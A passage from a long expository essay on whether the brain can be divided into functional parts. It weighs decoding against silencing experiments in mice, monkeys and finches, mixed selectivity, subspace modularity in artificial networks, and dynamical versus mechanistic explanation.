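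These regions ranged from the visual thalamus to motor areas of the hindbrain. Findling and colleagues argue from this that the brain does not add expectations to the evidence only at the last step, in a few decision-making areas. When no patch was visible, the decoded expectation predicted which way the mouse would turn, so it was related to something the mouse used. But this does not show which regions' copies of the expectation influenced the turn.

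The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once* reported that making a decision engages neurons across the entire brain. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *First "Complete" Map of Brain Activity in Mice Revealed* (2025), the map contradicts a hierarchical view of information processing. The visual data don't fit this claim well, because the signal passed through the traditional sequence of areas. The claim fits the choice signals better, because they appeared at similar times in parts of the cortex, midbrain and hindbrain. Long Ding, a neuroscientist outside the collaboration, raised the essential objection in The Transmitter, asking where the brain uses the information that is reflected everywhere.

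Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision, but they also write that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. I think the second claim goes too far. A region can carry a signal about the choice without contributing to the behaviour, so the recordings only rule out a model in which just a few systems carry such signals.

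### Information present and information used

A decoder measures what an outside observer could work out from a recording. Suppose one region computes a choice between left and right, and a hundred neurons elsewhere receive a copy of the result so faint that a guess from any one of them would be right only 58 per cent of the time. If the neurons' random fluctuations are independent, averaging all hundred raises the accuracy to about 98 per cent. The observer could then read the choice from neurons that had no part in making it. Real neurons share some of their fluctuations, so the gain is smaller, but a decoder's accuracy still depends heavily on how many neurons it uses. That accuracy is weak evidence about whether anything else in the brain responds to those neurons.

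Such copies have several plausible causes. An animal's own movement changes what it sees and feels, and a sensory area that receives a copy of the motor command can discount the change. A decision made in one area may feed back to the areas that supplied the evidence. Movement also goes along with arousal, which alters activity in many brain areas. Hu and colleagues cite a similar case in artificial networks, where language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

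A brain can have both a broadcast signal and specialised parts, as the fruit fly's seems to. In *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*, Schaffer, Mishra and colleagues (2023) imaged about 1,400 neurons at a time in the upper third of the central brain while flies ran on a ball, groomed or rested. The activity of most neurons followed running. In one fly, the average activity of all the imaged neurons had a correlation of 0.90 with running. Grooming, which is also precise but uses fewer limbs, engaged few neurons. When the researchers subtracted everything related to these behaviours, much of the remaining activity came from small clusters of neighbouring neurons, each with its own pattern.

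Earlier experiments showed that switching on particular small groups of neurons can make a fly attack, court or lay eggs. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that such specialized circuits also receive information about what the animal as a whole is doing. If so, running signals would appear across most of the fly's brain, and a map of them would show almost nothing about how the brain divides its work. The mouse map could be misleading in the same way, and recording more neurons would not show whether it is.

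### Switching regions off

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) recorded from and silenced the cortex of mice doing a closely related task. Patches could appear on both sides at once, and the mouse had to turn the wheel towards the stronger one, or hold the wheel still if no patch appeared. The mice in the silencing experiments carried a gene that made their inhibitory neurons respond to blue light, so a laser aimed through the skull could shut down a small area of cortex within milliseconds. On each laser trial, the researchers aimed it at one site, chosen at random from 52 across the upper surface of the cortex.

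Signals about whether the mouse was about to move at all covered almost the whole imaged surface. They were most common in the primary motor and touch areas, where 15 and 20 per cent of neurons carried them. Yet silencing those areas did not make the mice any less likely to turn the wheel. With the motor area silenced they turned it more slowly, by about a fifth at peak speed. Information about the patches was confined mainly to the visual cortex and one frontal area, and those were the only places where silencing changed which way the mice turned. It reduced turns towards the patch on the opposite side by 35 per cent for the visual cortex and 22 per cent for the frontal area. (Each half of the brain mostly handles the opposite side of the visual field.)

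The two areas also differed in timing. Briefer pulses disrupted choices if they hit the visual cortex up to 130 milliseconds after the patch appeared, or the frontal area between 52 and 174 milliseconds. The mice typically began to turn at 273 milliseconds. In each area, the period when silencing disrupted choices matched the period when the neurons carried the most information about the patch.

The researchers then built a small model in which a circuit somewhere below the cortex adds up evidence for each side:

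Evidence for left = a + b × (right visual activity) − c × (left visual activity) + d × (right frontal activity) + e × (left frontal activity)

Evidence for right has the same form with the sides swapped. The letters are numbers that the researchers estimated from recordings, without using any silencing data, and d was larger than e. More evidence for a side makes a turn to that side more probable relative to both a turn to the other side and holding still.

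Suppose a patch appears on the right, which excites the left visual cortex, and the laser silences that area. Evidence for right falls because it loses its main support, and evidence for left rises because the left visual cortex no longer subtracts from it. The mouse should therefore make more wrong turns. Silencing the left frontal area instead lowers the evidence for both sides, though more for right, so the mouse should more often stay still, without making more wrong turns. A further silencing experiment gave results close to both predictions.

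This is a successful decomposition on a small scale. It has two parts, each with a specified contribution, and a rule for combining them that predicts what happens when either part is missing. It does not locate the circuit that makes the choice. Neurons that predicted the direction of the turn were rare in the cortex, at most 3 per cent in any area reported, so Zatka-Haas and colleagues think the selection probably happens below the cortex. The brain-wide map later found strong choice signals in the midbrain and hindbrain, which fits that guess.

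In a more famous case, a monkey watches a moving pattern and reports its direction with an eye movement. Neurons in a parietal area called LIP gradually increase their firing as the monkey watches, faster when the motion is clearer, as if they were adding up evidence. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to motion. They measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

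Then they injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but spares passing fibres. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, which was within the range of chance. In a separate task, where the monkeys could freely choose between two targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection less often, which shows that the drug did work in LIP.

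MT could have the weaker choice signal and still matter more because it supplies the evidence through many neurons at once. The decision depends on the whole group, so a random fluctuation in one neuron barely affects it. A neuron that receives the finished decision from elsewhere can predict it much better without contributing to it. The choice signal in a single area may also combine activity that contributes to the decision with activity that results from it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice signals in visual areas before and after silencing, and reports that signals from different sources occupy different frequency bands of the local electrical activity.

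The conclusion about LIP has been challenged. Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas were taking over during or across sessions and found none. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that silencing LIP on one side did bias monkeys' decisions, and that the bias faded while the neurons were still silent, both within a session and more gradually over repeated sessions. Averaging over a session, in monkeys that have already had time to adapt, could hide such an effect. LIP may therefore contribute to the decision without being necessary for it.

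*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* examines which step of a decision a brain area performs, not only whether the area matters. It reports experiments that silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, while recording from LIP. Activity in LIP then built up for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey decided, 26 pulses per second instead of 21. LIP was still accumulating evidence, but the step that ends the accumulation had become harder to trigger. This suggests that different areas perform different steps of the decision, with the stopping rule applied downstream of LIP.

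### How silencing itself misleads

Silencing a region can make it look more important than it is. The clearest evidence in Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, comes from zebra finches, whose males learn a single courtship song and repeat it precisely. A small region called Nif excites another, HVC, which generates the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into Nif to silence it, the song degraded within about 20 minutes into something like a young bird's babbling. When they destroyed Nif in other birds, the song was close to normal when the birds next sang, two days later. The birds had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned it.

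To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered, mostly within hours, and by the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form. They attribute the recovery to neurons adjusting their own excitability to keep their activity near its usual level.

To see how this could work, suppose each neuron in a chain needs 10 units of input to fire and gets 8 from the neuron before it and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, and the chain stops. If the silent neurons gradually become more excitable, until 7 units are enough, the chain runs again. The order of firing was stored in the chain all along, and Nif only supplied extra input. Otchy and colleagues call such an input *permissive*, as opposed to an *instructive* one, which supplies information or computation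 that the rest of the circuit lacks. Their simulation of HVC, which worked this way, also reproduced how the recovering birds sang too slowly for a while and often broke off early.

A similar result came from rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats that had lost the same area performed as before when first tested five to ten days later.

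The timescale of the interference may matter as well. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes 200-millisecond pulses of light aimed at the endings of Nif's fibres in HVC during song, which left the song intact in four birds. The results for MT and the mouse visual cortex look more reliable than the one for Nif, because a general disruption of downstream circuits would be unlikely to produce effects that follow the layout of the senses so closely. Monkeys lost sensitivity to motion in one part of the screen, and mice ignored patches on one side. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports an even more specific effect, in which silencing the column of cortex that serves a single whisker shifted mice's judgements about that whisker in the predicted direction.

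Silencing can also make a region look less important than it is, if another region can do the same work. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that received a cue, waited, and then made the movement it indicated. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain fired in a pattern that predicted the movement. Silencing one side for part of the wait disturbed the pattern there, but the pattern quickly returned once the silencing ended. After the researchers silenced both sides, it did not return before the wait was over. In other mice, they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and each side could still maintain the pattern.

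These results are informative because different arrangements predict different combinations of them:

| Possible arrangement | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated copies of the plan | Stays lost on that side | Lost | Kept |
| One loop that needs both sides | Lost on both sides | Lost | Lost |
| Plan stored elsewhere and sent to both sides | Restored | Restored | Kept |
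| Two linked stores, each able to work alone | Restored | Lost | Kept |
| **Result** | **Restored** | **Not restored during the wait** | **Kept** |

The recovery after silencing one side shows that the information had survived somewhere and could return. Silencing both sides prevented the recovery, so the information must have come from the intact premotor cortex rather than some third place. This does not show whether each side can hold the plan alone, because the silenced side might have supported the other before and after the laser was on. Cutting the connection between them shows that each side can. Together, the results show a pair of coupled, partly redundant modules, each of which can store the plan and restore the other's copy. Each module may include tissue beneath the cortex that exchanges signals with its cortical neurons. This arrangement is much more specific than Lashley's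 equipotentiality, in which any intact part of an area can stand in for the rest.

If Li and colleagues had silenced only one side and looked only at the finished movement, they could easily have concluded that the premotor cortex was unimportant during the wait. Other pairs of brain areas can also compensate for each other. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus can each trigger eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, notes that monkeys recover from the permanent loss of either area but not of both. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, silencing two forelimb areas together impaired mice more than silencing either one alone. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that when experimenters suppressed one side, neurons on the other side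 began to signal the eye movements that the suppressed side would normally have handled. Language models can also compensate when researchers ablate some of their parts.

So the motor and touch areas that Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced without effect may still contribute. They point out that the other half of the brain might have compensated, or that the command to move might be spread so widely that silencing one spot at a time barely weakens it. Testing these possibilities would require silencing several regions together, and the 201 regions in the main analyses of the brain-wide map form 20,100 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples.

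### Missing parts or missed parts?

Of the three readings of "resist", these experiments best support the one in which parts exist but common methods miss or misidentify them. Decoding suggested that LIP was central to a decision, but monkeys could make that decision almost as well without it. Brief silencing suggested that a finch needs Nif to produce its song, and this also turned out to be wrong. In each case, a different experiment revealed the error. Where researchers combined recording with several kinds of silencing, as in the mouse premotor cortex, they found parts with distinguishable roles and could explain how those parts interact.

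Silencing different areas had very unequal effects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain has no separable parts. Shutting down one area removed most of a monkey's sensitivity to motion, while shutting down another that was full of signals about the same decision had almost no effect. The view could still be right about the command to start moving, which none of these studies traced to a particular place. These studies all used simple, heavily practised tasks, where a division of labour may be easiest to find.

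It is harder to judge from this evidence whether the full account would be too large to grasp. The model of the mouse's choice fits on one line, but it predicts only average behaviour in one task and doesn't describe the circuit that makes the choice. The variables that Meshulam and colleagues measured explained only a small share of the activity of single neurons, and most of that activity had no known connection to the task.

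## Can neurons that respond to many things still form separate parts?

Silencing experiments have identified parts of the brain as small as the column of cortex that serves a single whisker. Smaller parts are harder to isolate this way because neighbouring neurons often have different responses, and many single neurons respond to several things, so switching one off disturbs everything it contributes to. If every part has to be a group of neurons with one job, decomposition may fail before it reaches the scale at which the brain computes. But a part could be a pattern of activity across many neurons, and one neuron can belong to many patterns.

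### From single neurons to populations

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that a neuron near the top of a sensory system stands for something about as specific as the meaning of a word. He thought a person perceives a whole scene when a small selection of these neurons, perhaps about a thousand, fires strongly. If he was right, a list of what each neuron stands for would be most of an explanation of perception.

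The most famous evidence for such neurons came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find the source of the seizures. One unit responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else the patient saw. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells, because they respond to a person or thing rather than to a particular image of it.

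The patient's neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston could probably respond to other things too, because the team would hardly ever have found a neuron reserved for one person. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 things and a session tests 100 of them. A neuron that responded to only one of the 20,000 would have a 1 in 200 chance of responding to anything in the session, but about one unit in seven responded to something. The team had chosen pictures that the patients knew well, and many units mixed pulses from several neurons, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Some of the same researchers later estimated that a typical neuron in this region responds to between 50 and 150 different things. The recordings also didn't show that anyone needs these neurons to recognise Aniston. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can still recognise those they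 knew well before the injury, so concept cells may have more to do with forming memories of a person.

In the motor cortex, selectivity is much broader. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues (1986) recorded from neurons there while monkeys reached in various directions. A typical neuron fired fastest for one preferred direction and gradually more slowly as the reach turned away from it. The researchers represented each neuron as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, with its length set by how far the neuron's firing rate was above average. The sum of these arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the reach.

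An example with two neurons shows how their combined firing can identify the direction of a reach. One prefers rightward reaches and the other upward reaches. Each fires 20 pulses a second on average, plus 10 times the cosine of the angle between the reach and its preferred direction. For a reach 30 degrees above rightward, they fire at 28.7 and 25. The upward neuron's rate alone doesn't identify the reach, since it would also fire at 25 for a reach 30 degrees above leftward. Subtracting the average of 20 from each rate leaves 8.7 and 5. An arrow of length 8.7 pointing right and one of length 5 pointing up add up to an arrow 30 degrees above rightward, which is the direction of the reach.

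The population vector is a way for researchers to decode neural activity, so it does not show that the monkey's nervous system adds up arrows. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the motor cortex represents direction, but the population vector persuaded many of them to look for information in groups of neurons. Hu and colleagues point out that research on image-recognition networks later followed a similar course. Researchers found single units that detected particular objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

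### Mixed selectivity

In the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour, many neurons have no obvious speciality. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. In the recognition version of the task, the monkey then saw another pair and reported whether it matched. In the recall version, it saw three pictures together and picked out the two it remembered, in the right order. Many neurons showed mixed selectivity, which means they responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular version of the task.

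Rigotti and colleagues removed individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task from their data, and could still decode that aspect from the population. Two imaginary neurons illustrate how this is possible. Neuron X fires on recall trials with picture A and on recognition trials with picture B. Neuron Y fires whenever the picture is A. Averaged over pictures, neither fires more in recall than in recognition, so neither is selective for the version of the task. Yet if both fire, the trial must be recall with picture A, and if only Y fires, it must be recognition with picture A. An observer who sees both neurons can always tell which version it is.

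Mixing also makes some jobs easier for the neurons that receive the signals. Suppose a receiving neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It should fire when either the trial is a recall trial or the picture is A, but not both. With only one input neuron for each condition, no choice of weights works, because each input alone must exceed the threshold, so both together will exceed it too. Adding a third input neuron that fires only when both conditions are true solves the problem, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5.

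| Trial | Recall neuron | Picture A neuron | Mixed neuron | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, picture B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, picture B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recognition, picture A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recall, picture A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron whose activity was the sum of the first two would not help, because the receiving neuron can already compute that sum. Each new nonlinear mixture adds a dimension, which is another independent way for the population's activity to vary, and more dimensions let a simple receiving neuron make more distinctions. Rigotti and colleagues found that the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, and that this drop disappeared when the researchers left nonlinear mixing out of the analysis. The result links mixing to performance, although inattention could have caused both the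 drop and the mistakes.

It is less clear how common such neurons are. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the mixing produces a continuous range of responses rather than separate categories of neurons. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys compared two numbers. Some neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, and others responded to combinations. Neural activity represented the decision along the same few dimensions for every number, and the researchers could decode the decision for pairs that the decoder had not been trained on.

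Such generalisation would be difficult if every neuron responded to its own arbitrary combination of variables, because a new combination would produce a pattern of activity unrelated to the old ones. A brain that has to cope with new situations would therefore benefit from representing some variables separately, even if the same neurons respond to several of them.

### Patterns as parts

Suppose two neurons each respond to both the motion and colour of a stimulus. Measured relative to a resting level, neuron 1's activity is the motion signal plus the colour signal, and neuron 2's is the motion signal minus the colour signal. If the motion signal is 3 and the colour signal is 1, the neurons' values are 4 and 2. Silencing either neuron corrupts both signals, but half the sum of the two values is always the motion signal, and half the difference is always the colour signal.

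On a graph with one neuron's activity on each axis, motion moves the activity along one diagonal and colour moves it along the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis. Each of these directions is a one-dimensional subspace, though a subspace can have many dimensions. One variable can also be removed without changing the other. Subtracting the two neurons' average activity, 3, from each leaves 1 and −1, which removes the motion signal and keeps the colour signal at 1.

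Turning the axes works here because the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that neuron 2 carries motion plus twice the colour signal, so that the same stimulus gives 4 and 5. The directions for motion and colour are now only about 18 degrees apart, and no rotation gives each its own axis. The signals can still be separated, because colour is neuron 2 minus neuron 1, and motion is twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2. But this makes the result more sensitive to noise. An error of 0.5 in neuron 1, for example, becomes an error of 1 in the motion signal. The sensitivity increases as the directions get closer together, and if they are very close, the separation would be of little use to a real system.

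### Removing patterns from artificial networks

These three cases correspond to the three kinds of modularity in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026). The strictest kind requires different functions to use different units. A looser kind requires only that some rotation gives each function its own subspace. The loosest also allows limited stretching and slanting, which they call a bounded linear map. Each kind includes the one before it, because sorting units into groups is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a linear map.

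Saha and colleagues ran their main test on recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys. For a pair of tasks, A and B, they trained a map that divided the network's activity into a subspace sufficient for A, another sufficient for B, and a remainder. They then ran the network on new trials, and at every time step they applied the map, set one subspace to zero, converted the result back into unit activity and let the network continue.

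They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

Index = smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy − larger of the two unintended losses

The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose removing subspace A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing subspace B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The score is demanding because a single weak intended effect or large side effect lowers it.

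Earlier work suggested that the answer would depend on the rule each unit applies to its summed input. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues found clusters of specialised units in networks with a rule called softplus, whose output is never negative and is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. They found no such clusters with another rule, tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. A likely reason is that a softplus unit can output almost nothing during a task, whereas a tanh unit with a strongly negative input still has a large effect on other units.

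Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with two tasks that have no computation in common. In one, the network had to point away from a stimulus, and in the other it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units were specialised, meaning that their activity had over three times as much variance in one task as in the other. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent were. The scores were:

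| How the network was divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has no modules by the usual test, which is to silence units. Even the best grouping of units found by a search scored only 0.08. However, the network contains two patterns of activity that can each be removed with largely separate effects, though their score of 0.47 means there is still a good deal of overlap or incomplete impairment.

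A flexible enough map might produce a separation that has nothing to do with how the network works. To check, Saha and colleagues used ten other networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Maps trained on the correct answers scored 0.26 on the index on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The training procedure kept the version of each map that scored best on a stand-in for the index. This favours high scores, but it cannot explain why the shuffled maps scored so low.

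The method also failed on pairs of tasks that overlap. In one pair, both tasks required reporting the stronger of two stimuli, but one had a delay between the stimuli. The best score for this pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. The method looks for one part per task, and both tasks need the comparison, so these scores don't rule out separate parts for comparing stimuli and for remembering them.

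In 2024, Laura Driscoll and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. They found that networks trained on many tasks reuse dynamical motifs, their term for patterns of activity over time that each perform an operation, such as holding a direction in memory. In networks whose units could not have negative activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. They suspected that other networks had similar structure that did not line up with single units, and the tanh result supports that suspicion. The result also suggests that operations are better candidates for parts than whole tasks are, as they were for the face area.

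Saha and colleagues applied the same approach to larger models that recognise images or process language, but tested the subspaces there by retrieval rather than removal. In one image model, they looked for the images closest to a given picture within each subspace. Neighbours in the "style" subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the "content" subspace, which shared its content 5 times as often as the "style" neighbours did. When they sorted units into groups instead of using subspaces, both ratios were close to 1. They separated grammar from meaning in a similar way in language models of up to 1.5 billion weights, although sentences with matching meanings often shared words, which made the test for meaning easier.

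Retrieval is a kind of decoding, so these results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately. They are still relevant to the human language network, because grammar and word meaning could have separate patterns of activity even though they overlap in the same areas. When Saha and colleagues used their subspaces to predict brain scans, the meaning subspace predicted activity in the language areas better than the grammar subspace did, but the models' undivided activity predicted it better than either. None of these results show that the brain itself keeps grammar and meaning separate.

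A larger limitation is that the researcher has to specify which two functions to separate. The method can test a proposed division but can't find one, and someone who started from a list as bad as Gall's would learn only that most of the items do not separate. Other methods, such as the sparse autoencoders used on language models, search for components without a list. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one that splits the responses of single dopamine neurons into a part that reflects how noticeable an event is and a part that reflects its value. Ba also asks whether such components are the true ones, and extracting them from recordings cannot settle that. To remove a pattern from a brain, an experimenter would have to raise or lower the activity of each of thousands of neurons by a specific amount, moment by moment. Current techniques can control only a small fraction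 of the neurons involved.

### Connections or trajectories

If the parts are patterns, an explanation may not have to mention particular neurons. In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neurologist John Krakauer distinguished two views of what explains cognition, which they called Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. The first is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from neuron to neuron. On this view, cognition is explained by which neurons connect to which and what each does to the signals it receives. The second is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 how a network could store memories as stable patterns that its activity settles into. On this view, the state of a population of neurons is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, cognition is explained by how that point moves, and the wiring matters only insofar as it explains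 the movement. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, attribute the rise of the Hopfieldian view to large-scale recordings and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain much of cognition.

Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for cognition but expect the Sherringtonian view to hold for the spinal cord and the sense organs. One of their arguments is that a person can wave in the same way to say hello or to call for help. If thoughts worked like reflexes, each reason for waving would need its own pathway, and the number of pathways would become enormous. Some neurons involved in cognition are highly selective, which is an obvious objection to the Hopfieldian view. Grid cells, for example, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Barack and Krakauer answer that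 these responses come from the activity of the whole population.

They also favour the Hopfieldian view because any circuit can be redescribed as a point moving through a space, while the reverse may not be true. But we learn little about a particular circuit from a description that fits every possible one. The description becomes informative when it rules out some movements or predicts the effect of an intervention.

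The eye-position integrator is a good test, because both sides can claim it. Elastic tissue pulls the eye back towards the centre, so holding it to one side takes a steady pull from the muscles. The command to move the eye, however, is a brief burst of pulses that specifies a velocity. Neurons in the hindbrain add up these bursts and then keep firing at a rate that depends on where the eye should be. A simple model of their activity, x, is:

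Rate of change of x = (−x + w × x + input) / τ

Here τ is the time in which activity would fade without feedback, and w is the strength of the feedback. After the input stops, activity fades with a time constant of τ / (1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.995, the time constant is 20 seconds, long enough to hold the gaze. If w is exactly 1, activity stays at the level it had after the last burst. In a network, x is the strength of one pattern across many neurons, and all other patterns fade quickly. The states in which activity can hold steady then form a line, which theorists call a line attractor.

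The equation does not specify where the feedback comes from. Goldfish have a group of integrator neurons on each side of the brain, and the two groups inhibit each other. According to one theory, this mutual inhibition supplies the feedback, since a neuron that suppresses its own suppressor excites itself. Emre Aksay and colleagues (2007) silenced one side. Contrary to the theory, firing on the other side drifted over only half the range of eye positions and held steady over the rest. The researchers concluded that each side sustains its own activity and that the inhibition coordinates the two.

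Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) later mapped the connections in part of a larval zebrafish's hindbrain. When they grouped strongly connected neurons, they found one module for eye movements and another for body movements, much as Simon's idea of near decomposability would suggest. A model built from the measured wiring predicted how the neurons encode eye position. Researchers have also traced a ring attractor to identified neurons in the fly's compass. In these cases, the same explanation includes both the trajectory of neural activity and the wiring.

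### One task, two explanations

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) gives the best-known Hopfieldian explanation of a more flexible ability. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots. On some trials a cue told them to report the main direction of motion, and on others the main colour. Neurons in and around the frontal eye field responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and choice. Mante and colleagues combined recordings from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons, most made at different times, and found the direction in the population's activity that best matched each variable. In one monkey, the directions for all four variables were distinct. In the other, the direction for colour was hard to tell apart from the one for choice, so the results for colour were ambiguous.

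Motion shifted the activity in this area almost as much when the monkey had to ignore the motion as when it had to report it. Strong irrelevant motion caused a larger shift than moderate relevant motion, although it had almost no effect on what the monkey chose. A standard theory had predicted instead that the brain would filter out the irrelevant information before it reached this area.

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task and analysed it to find out how the same input could matter in one context and not in the other. The network had an approximate line attractor, with one choice at each end. Evidence pushed the activity off the line, and it then relaxed back, usually to a different point. How far it had moved along the line depended on a *selection vector*, which gives the weight of each kind of push. Suppose motion pushes by 3 towards the left-hand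 choice and colour by 2 towards the right-hand one. If the cue sets the weights to 1 for motion and 0 for colour, the activity ends up 3 units further left. If the weights are 0 and 1, the same input leaves it 2 units further right, because only the way the activity relaxes has changed.

Later work has made this explanation less secure. Saha and colleagues trained ten motion-and-colour networks on a version of this task. In each network, they found the single direction that best predicted motion and the one that best predicted colour, as Mante and colleagues had done in the monkeys. Removing these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace cut accuracy on the matching judgement by about 39 per cent and hardly affected the other judgement. The networks' decisions therefore did not depend on the directions that an observer would plot.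 The monkeys' neural activity is also more complicated than four directions suggest. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that it represents context, choice and evidence each along several dimensions, and that it first accumulates evidence steadily and then begins to rotate.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model directly to the monkey recordings. In one, as in the earlier network, the prefrontal cortex processed the same inputs differently in each context. In the other, the prefrontal cortex always worked in the same way, but its inputs changed slightly with the context. Both fitted the recordings about equally well and reproduced the trajectories that had seemed to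 rule out changes in the input.

In one model, the prefrontal cortex does the selection, and in the other, the areas that supply its input do at least part of it. The trajectory of activity in the prefrontal population cannot show which model is right, but recording from the input areas, or silencing them, could. This is a strong reason not to treat the wiring between areas as a secondary detail.

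### Is a dynamical explanation still a mechanism?

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience don't use localization and decomposition. They define mechanistic explanation by its use of these two strategies, so they conclude that philosophers who favour mechanisms must either broaden that definition to cover these cases or admit that there are counterexamples. They were responding to David Kaplan and Carl Craver, and to Kaplan and Bechtel, who argued in two 2011 papers that a dynamical model explains a biological phenomenon only if a mechanism underlies it.

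One of Kaplan and Craver's examples was a model of finger movements. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation, and gradually speed up, suddenly switch to moving them in mirror symmetry. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with a single variable, φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

Rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Alternation is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a, and the ratio of b to a falls as the movement speeds up. The model predicts the switch well. But φ, a and b do not correspond to anything in particular in the nervous system, so Kaplan and Craver regard the equation as a precise description of what needs explaining. They hold that a model explains when its variables stand for parts, activities or properties of the mechanism and the relations between the variables match the causal relations between those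 things.

The eye-position integrator meets this standard, since researchers have traced x and w to identified groups of neurons and their connections. Mante and colleagues' account meets it only partly. It has a component for each kind of evidence, one for the accumulated choice, and one for the context, along with a rule for how they interact, so it is a decomposition in Bechtel and Richardson's sense. But it does not localize these components in particular neurons or even, after the work of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, in a particular area. On this example, Silberstein and Chemero are right that explanation can proceed without localization, but they have not shown that it can proceed without decomposition.

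Researchers have to intervene on a network to show that a pattern of activity is really a part, because the activity of any population has infinitely many directions and a theorist can call any of them a component. Neurologists apply the same standard to a patch of cortex. In Saha and colleagues' networks, removing the learned subspaces had selective effects, but removing randomly oriented ones did not.

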